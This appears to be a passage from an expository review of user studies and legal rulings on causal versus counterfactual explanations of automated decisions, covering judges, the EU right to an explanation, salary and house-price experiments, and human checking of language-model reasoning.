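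At first, all eight judges thought the counterfactuals described real changes to the defendant's record. One asked whether the man now had one missed court date instead of two, and when another counterfactual added a pending charge, the same judge asked what the charge was. The two boxes confused them further, because a record can't become better and worse at once. Some judges changed their decisions because of these imaginary facts. In a real court, a judge who did so might detain someone for a conviction that never happened.

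Once the researchers explained that the changes were hypothetical, the judges disregarded them and largely kept their original decisions. One asked, "If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?" The judges saw their job as deciding about the actual defendant. When Yacoby and colleagues write that the counterfactuals did not alter decisions, they mean decisions made after this correction.

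The first four judges received only a description of the explanations. The other four also saw a live presentation with examples of how a judge might use them. Nearly all of these judges could then explain correctly what a counterfactual was, but they still misread the counterfactuals in the cases and then ignored them.

Yacoby and colleagues think legal training is the likely reason. Judges routinely reason counterfactually about what people did. To decide whether a careless driver caused an injury, for example, a judge asks whether the victim would have been hurt if the driver had taken more care. The explanations in the study instead changed the defendant's past record to show how the scoring system worked, and judges don't normally ask what would follow if a defendant had a different record.

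This explanation is plausible, but the study had no group of non-judges, so it can't show that legal training matters. The procedure may also have encouraged the mistake. The judges made a decision, then saw new boxes of facts and had to say whether they wanted to change their minds, so they may reasonably have assumed that the facts were meant to be relevant. One judge reported assuming this.

The judges also varied in how much attention they paid to the recommendation. One said they never looked at it when deciding in court, while others deferred to it when the scores were very high or very low, or for the sake of consistency. Someone who gives a recommendation little weight has little reason to care how different inputs would have changed it.

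One judge did describe a case where a counterfactual could help. If a defendant had missed hearings years ago but had since been through treatment and turned his life around, the judge might want to know what the system would recommend without those missed hearings. The judge said that a very large jump in the recommendation would raise doubts about the mathematics, but also that if one extra fact could move a defendant from B to E, the original recommendation might not be restrictive enough. The researchers had expected a fragile recommendation to lose influence, but a judge could instead treat the fragility as a reason to be harsher, even though nothing about the defendant had changed.

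In the treatment example, the judge chooses which change to ask about. This is a "what if" question in the older classification of users' questions, and Yacoby and colleagues suggest letting judges ask such questions instead of giving them a long list of answers. The imaging review describes a "judicial" format that gives doctors evidence for and against a diagnosis, so they can compare two conclusions about the same patient without having to imagine a different one. In a test with ten participants, the format improved accuracy and helped them judge when to trust the system.

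The study did not test causal explanations, so it does not show that judges prefer them. Several judges said they cared most about the charge and the details of the defendant's record. A causal explanation such as "the system recommends D because he missed two court dates" would at least be about the actual defendant. But judges already have the record, so this explanation might disappoint them as much as the causal ones disappointed people in the first SafeLimit study.

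### The same explanation for the defendant

A defendant can't change his record either, so he can't act on a counterfactual about it. But the list that the judge sets aside as irrelevant could still help his defence. Suppose it shows that with one missed court date instead of two, the recommendation would have been C instead of D. His lawyer then knows which entry to check, and can argue that he missed one hearing because he was in hospital.

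People affected by a decision also care whether it was fair. Yacoby and colleagues cite experiments by Binns and colleagues (2018) and Dodge and colleagues (2019) as evidence that the way an explanation is presented can change how fair people think a decision is. Fairness ratings measure something different from preference. If a student learns that the law school model described by Wachter and colleagues would have predicted a better grade had she been white, she should think less of the decision, and her lower opinion of it means the explanation worked. An explanation that hid the role of race might get a higher fairness rating and be worse for her. A bank that chose its explanations by their fairness ratings would have an incentive to choose the least revealing one.

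### A refused phone contract

In Europe, people affected by automated decisions have a legal right to an explanation. The leading case on what that explanation must contain is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy enough.

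CK asked why. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting" and sent her a score. Strangely, this score suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court decided in 2019 that the agency had not explained enough, or at least had not properly justified its silence, but the authority responsible for enforcing that decision in Vienna took no action. When CK challenged this, a Vienna court asked an expert what the agency ought to disclose. The expert's list included:

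- the data about CK that went into the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the law required.

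The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that significantly affect them. The Court of Justice held that this is a genuine right to an explanation. A company must explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data, even if the system is complex. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used.

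Sending someone the formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this standard, because most people could not understand either. This matches Miller's conclusion that people expect a few selected causes instead of a complete list, although the court based its view on the wording and purpose of the law, not on evidence about preferences.

The court then said that, for profiling of the kind used on CK, the Vienna court could find it "sufficiently transparent and intelligible" to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This allows a national court to accept such counterfactual information, as one possibility among others, but does not oblige companies to provide it. The court also did not say that one counterfactual is enough. "If you had lived at your address for two years longer, you would have passed" describes one change to one fact.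 It doesn't tell CK whether the agency also used her age or sex, and the court said she must be able to understand which of her data the agency used.

Companies sometimes reply that an explanation would reveal a trade secret. Under the ruling, they can't refuse on that ground alone. They have to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. The Court of Justice found that EU law doesn't permit Austria's rule, which generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

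### What the law asks for and what people like

The right to an explanation belongs to the person whose data the system used, not to a doctor or official who consults a score about someone else. According to the judgment, its main purpose is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. This covers two of the three aims that Wachter and colleagues list for explanations, understanding a decision and contesting it, but not the third, getting a better result next time.

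That affects which counterfactuals are useful. As in the law school example, an unchangeable fact may still be grounds for contesting a decision. If CK would have been given the contract had she been a man with otherwise identical data, she would have strong grounds for a complaint. A company that showed her only actionable changes, because studies find that people tend to prefer them, could leave out what she most needed to know.

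The law also requires the explanation to describe what the company actually did, which satisfaction ratings can't measure. CK's first explanation was short and probably pleasant to read, because it gave her a score that showed her to be a good customer, but it didn't fit the decision. A person who sees only one decision about herself usually can't notice such a mismatch, and CK could notice it only because the operator had refused her. In preference studies, researchers usually make sure that the explanations match the system's decisions, so participants don't need to consider this.

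User studies are most relevant to the requirement that an explanation be intelligible. A company would do better to test what people can work out from an explanation than to ask whether they like it. In the SafeLimit and ChemSafe experiments, neither causal nor counterfactual explanations had a clear advantage when people predicted decisions. But those experiments didn't test whether readers could spot a mistake in their data or a reason to object, which someone in CK's position has to do.

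US credit law starts from causal reasons, which can be as brief as "length of residence". In the European case, CK might have learned from a list of such reasons which of her data had counted against her, but she would have learned little about how the agency had used them. Under that ruling, a company in Europe would be safer sending a letter that listed all the data behind her score and then stated which changes would have led to a contract. Such a letter would also resemble the combination that 12 of the clinicians asked for.

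## Whether the preferred explanation is also the more useful one

An explanation can change what people believe or do without their noticing, and in that case their ratings can't show whether it helped them. In the first SafeLimit and ChemSafe experiment, for example, people preferred counterfactual explanations but did not predict significantly better with them. Other researchers who looked for such effects directly found that counterfactual explanations can give people false ideas about cause and effect and can persuade them to change their minds, while any gains in understanding were small or uncertain. Most of these studies did not compare counterfactuals with causal "because" explanations, so they are better evidence about the risks of counterfactuals than about which form is more useful.

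### Office plants and salaries

In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked 93 people to advise an imaginary friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. Participants considered nine factors. Some, such as an advanced degree, plausibly raise a salary. Others seem irrelevant, such as an office plant, or are more likely to result from a high salary, such as renting a penthouse.

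There were three groups of about 30 people:

- The control group read only about the factors.
- The prediction group also read that an AI system used these factors and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000.
- The explanation group read all this and a counterfactual for each factor. For example, if Tom had owned an office plant, the AI system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000.

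Participants answered two main questions about each factor on a scale from 0 to 100. For an office plant, the first was whether they expected people who have one to earn higher salaries, which is about whether plants are a sign of high pay. The second was whether they would recommend that Tom get one to try to raise his salary, which is about whether plants cause high pay.

The explanation group recommended the factors more strongly than either other group (p < .001 for both). But they did not consider the factors significantly better signs of a high salary than the prediction group did (p = .36). The counterfactuals seem to have changed what people thought would help Tom without changing how informative they thought the factors were.

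Tešić and Hahn describe the effect as relatively small (η² = .03), so differences between groups account for about 3% of the variation in the answers. Much of the rest is presumably there because everyone recommends a degree more than a plant, so the figure may understate the shift for any single factor. The figure also matches a calculation that treats the 837 recommendations (nine from each of 93 people) as if each came from a different person, which makes the p-values only a rough guide.

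The groups' recommendations did not differ significantly on the degree or on working in the public or private sector, factors that people already thought mattered. They did differ on the other seven factors taken together. The explanations therefore had their clearest effect on advice that was mostly unlikely to help Tom.

### A statement about the model, read as one about the world

These two sentences are easy to confuse:

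- If Tom had owned an office plant, the AI system would have predicted a higher salary.
- If Tom had owned an office plant, he would have had a higher salary.

Changing an input can change a model's prediction without changing the real outcome. Suppose people with office plants earn more on average because well-paid people are more likely to have their own offices. A model trained on their data may learn to predict higher salaries for plant owners. Changing an employee's entry for plants would then change the predicted salary, but the employer would still pay the same.

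The confusion does less harm when the model's output determines the outcome. If a bank approves everyone its model approves, an applicant who changes the right input gets her loan. This is true even if the model is bad. If it favored people with safety deposit boxes, renting one would get her the loan, though it wouldn't make her any more likely to repay. A hospital's risk score is more like Tom's salary, because a change that lowers the score may not help the patient.

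Karimi and colleagues propose that systems look for the smallest set of actions that would produce the desired result, instead of the nearest set of inputs. This would rule out the advice about plants, but it requires knowledge of what causes what, which a model trained only to predict salaries doesn't provide.

The participants' mistake was understandable. In the scenario, they had found the AI system while looking for ways to help Tom, and by Hilton's rules of conversation, a remark about office plants should be relevant to that search. A causal explanation might have misled them just as much. "The AI system predicted a low salary because Tom has no office plant" also describes the model but sounds like a hint. Tešić and Hahn did not test such sentences.

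Another experiment, with 271 new participants, tested a correction. About half read a note saying that AI systems learn correlations, and that a factor correlated with higher salaries does not necessarily cause them. For the explanation group, the note added that the explanations were also about these correlations. People who received counterfactuals with the note recommended the factors less strongly than those who received counterfactuals alone (p = .01), and about as strongly as the prediction group.

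Even with the note, people who read the counterfactuals still recommended the factors more than the control groups did, according to a table in the preprint by Tešić and Hahn. In this second experiment, just learning that an AI system used the factors raised recommendations. The table gives p = .02 for the extra effect of the counterfactuals, so this larger experiment supports the main finding less strongly than the first one did. (The article's text attaches that figure to a different comparison.) Participants also saw a reminder of the note before they answered, so a warning that users see once and click away might do less.

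### Single values and ranges

Röber and colleagues tested whether a counterfactual works better when it gives a range. In a point counterfactual, the AI system might have valued a house at €50,000 less if its living area had been 95 square metres. An interval counterfactual might instead give a range of 90 to 105 square metres (these areas are invented). The method looks for a range within which the lower valuation still holds, so the reader learns about many possible houses instead of one.

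The experiment had 236 participants, each in one of four groups, although the design is described as within-subject in the abstract. One group got no explanation, and the others got point counterfactuals, interval counterfactuals or feature importance scores, which are attributions like those in the study of nurses and physicians.

In the first part, participants saw a house's details, the AI system's valuation and their group's explanation, if it had one, and then estimated the true price. The interval group made smaller errors than the group with no explanation, by 0.16 standard deviations on the researchers' transformed scale (p < .05). Errors were also smaller with point counterfactuals (0.12, p = .079) and importance scores (0.10, p = .163), but these differences were not statistically significant.

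Röber and colleagues found no significant difference between any two kinds of explanation, though they conclude that intervals are clearly superior. Intervals led point counterfactuals by 0.04, and judging by the published p-values, that lead would have needed to be more than three times as large to be significant. Point counterfactuals and importance scores were even closer, so the experiment gives no reason to choose between them either.

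This task is also a doubtful measure of understanding. Participants could see the AI system's valuation, and they generally made larger errors when they relied on themselves than when they followed the system. Someone who moved her estimate closer to the valuation would probably have done better without understanding it. When participants later had to predict the system's valuations, no group did significantly better than another.

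In the last part, participants chose whether to estimate each price themselves or leave it to the AI system. Accurate estimates improved their chance of winning a £50 gift card. The interval group left the estimate to the system more often than the group with no explanation (p < .01), but only when all the details of the house were visible. Röber and colleagues treat this as a sign of trust, which was justified here because the system was fairly accurate. They did not vary its accuracy, so they can't tell whether people who read intervals would also have followed an inaccurate system. They also did not ask which explanations people liked.

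### Letting people adjust the counterfactuals

People might learn more from counterfactuals if they could decide which changes the system considers. *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 64 students in Karlsruhe. The students had half an hour to work out how a program sorted cases into two classes. Each case had five features, labelled A to E so that nobody could rely on outside knowledge, and only three affected the result.

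Whenever a student clicked a button, the program produced ten counterfactuals for a case. It searched for changes that switched the class while keeping this distance small:

distance = sum over features i of wᵢ · |xᵢ′ − xᵢ| / rangeᵢ

Here xᵢ is the feature's real value, xᵢ′ is its value in the counterfactual, rangeᵢ is the spread of values it can take, and wᵢ is a weight that sets how heavily the program penalizes changing it. One group had equal weights throughout, and another had weights that the program set at random each time. The third group set the weights with sliders and could exclude a feature. The sliders let people choose what counts as a "close" alternative, a choice Wachter and colleagues left to the designer.

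| Average | Fixed | Random | User-controlled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test of understanding (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Rating of own understanding (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Satisfaction with the explanations (1 to 7) | 4.60 | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Mental demand | 10.09 | 12.43 | 14.61 |
| Frustration | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |

The students with sliders explored about twice as much as those with fixed weights, but they did not build a better mental model of how the program works and were not significantly more satisfied. They also found the task more demanding and frustrating than the fixed group did. With about 21 people per group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, though the averages don't suggest one for understanding.

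Students with fixed weights reported understanding the program better than students with sliders did, although the two groups' test scores were about the same. Kölmel and colleagues suggest that this reflects an illusion of explanatory depth, which may be stronger when people see less of a system. The question may also have meant different things to the two groups. It asked whether they understood how the application's algorithm worked, and students with sliders may have taken "algorithm" to include the effects of the sliders.

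### Persuading people to take a gamble, or to avoid one

Counterfactual explanations can have a strong effect on decisions even when there is no right answer for them to reveal. Byrne (2026), in *Imaginative Thought*, gives figures for the experiments on risky choices that she ran with Dai and others. Participants imagined a disease that was expected to kill 600 people and chose between two programmes:

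- Programme A saves 200 people.
- Programme B has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.

On average, both programmes save 200 people. Most people choose the certain option, A, but when the same programmes are described by how many people will die, most choose the gamble.

Participants then learned that an AI system recommended the option they had rejected. About a fifth to a quarter of those who had made the usual choice switched, compared with about half when the recommendation came from a human expert. When the AI system's recommendation included the counterfactual explanation that the outcome in previous cases would have been worse with the participant's choice, between a third and nearly a half switched. The causal explanation, that the outcome in previous cases had been good because of the recommended programme, did not seem to increase switching.

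Byrne suggests that people first picture only part of the problem. They think of the 200 people programme A saves but not of the 400 it leaves to die, and a counterfactual prompts them to consider those deaths too. If so, the counterfactual is useful, because people who have considered both the lives saved and the deaths make a better-informed choice, whichever option they take.

A simpler explanation, however, is that the two forms contained different information, as with the SafeLimit sentences about Sarah. The counterfactual compares the two programmes, while the causal sentence gives only the good outcome of one. Someone who believes the counterfactual has a reason to switch programmes, but someone who believes only the causal sentence does not, because the other programme might have done even better. A fairer test would use a causal sentence with the same comparison, such as "the outcome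 was better than it would have been with A because B was chosen", though this already contains a counterfactual.

The explanations moved people towards whatever the system recommended. They did not simply make people bolder or more cautious, because the usual choice is the certain option in one version and the gamble in the other. Participants could not check the claim about previous cases, so a false one might have influenced them just as much.

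### A favourite format with more false alarms

A recent study of language models also compares what people like with what helps them, though it does not compare causal with counterfactual explanations. Language models often show the steps that supposedly led to an answer. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 write out its reasoning in six formats for problems in arithmetic, logic and general knowledge. They inserted an error into some of the texts and asked 50 people to find it. The table shows the three most popular formats.

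| Format | Chosen as favourite | False alarms | Errors located | Ease of understanding (1 to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.62 |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.12 |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.28 |

Participants reported errors in correct texts more than twice as often with the favourite format as with plain reasoning. But with 50 participants, the percentages correspond to 13 votes against 11, and apparently to five such false alarms in 26 texts against two in 26. Chance alone would produce a gap in false alarms at least that large about four times in ten.

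The difference in locating errors is much better evidence. People found the faulty step in nearly all the plain texts but in little more than half of those with a plan, and a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few texts. An orderly plan may make the reasoning look sound, or people may be unsure whether to blame the plan or the step that carries it out.

Only some of people's opinions were misleading. People rated plain reasoning the easiest to understand, and more of them chose it than any other format as the one that made errors easiest to detect. The plan won the overall vote and came first on three of the eight specific questions, including those about reliability and confidence in a decision. A designer who asked people which format helped them find mistakes would have picked a better one than a designer who asked which they preferred.

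### What preference is worth

The main argument for giving weight to preference is that an explanation can't help people who don't read it. Researchers pay participants to read explanations that people at home could ignore. In interviews about everyday intelligent systems, people often expected that reading an explanation would not be worth the effort. Lim and colleagues cite earlier work in which people checked an AI system's answers only when checking took little effort.

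An explanation that helps its readers less could do more good overall if more people read it. Suppose one explanation improves decisions by 10 percentage points among its readers, but only 30% of users read it, so the average gain across all users is 3 points. Another improves its readers' decisions by 5 points, but 80% of users read it, so the average gain is 4 points. The first would do better in a laboratory test where everyone reads the explanation.

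When two explanations are equally accurate and useful, it also seems reasonable to give people the one they prefer. This would apply if people understood a thermostat as well from an "if" explanation as from a "because" explanation. People are also sometimes the best judges of what they want from an explanation. They may want reassurance that a lamp isn't broken rather than the ability to predict what it will do next.

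One argument against relying on ratings alone is that they might not reveal problems people don't notice. For example, Tom's adviser doesn't notice that a sentence about a model has changed his beliefs about salaries. In the diabetes task, people given explanations followed the system's advice more often without making significantly more correct decisions.

People may also overlook benefits. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) compares explanations that list every feature behind an AI system's choice with ones that highlight how it differs from the choice a person would probably have made. As its title states, the second kind can improve people's own skill at making decisions. Someone who rates an explanation straight after reading it can hardly know whether it will have this effect. (A contrastive explanation can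 be causal, so this is not a point in favour of counterfactuals in particular.)

Deciding which preference to count is also difficult. In the Karlsruhe study, the group with sliders had the highest average satisfaction, though the difference was not significant, and also the most frustration. A designer could use these results to justify either keeping the sliders or removing them.

The two sides disagree less about principle than about how often people ignore an explanation because they dislike its form, which none of these studies measured. If this is common, ratings deserve considerable weight even when they don't predict understanding, but they matter much less if people read any short explanation that appears when they need it. Either way, where mistakes are dangerous, as with insulin, an explanation should first pass a test of how people act on it, because getting more people to read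 a misleading explanation makes things worse.

Researchers could measure this in smart homes where people scan a tag to request an explanation, as in the lab Trapp worked with. They could give some households causal explanations and others counterfactual ones, then count over several months how often people kept scanning and how often they went on to solve the problem.
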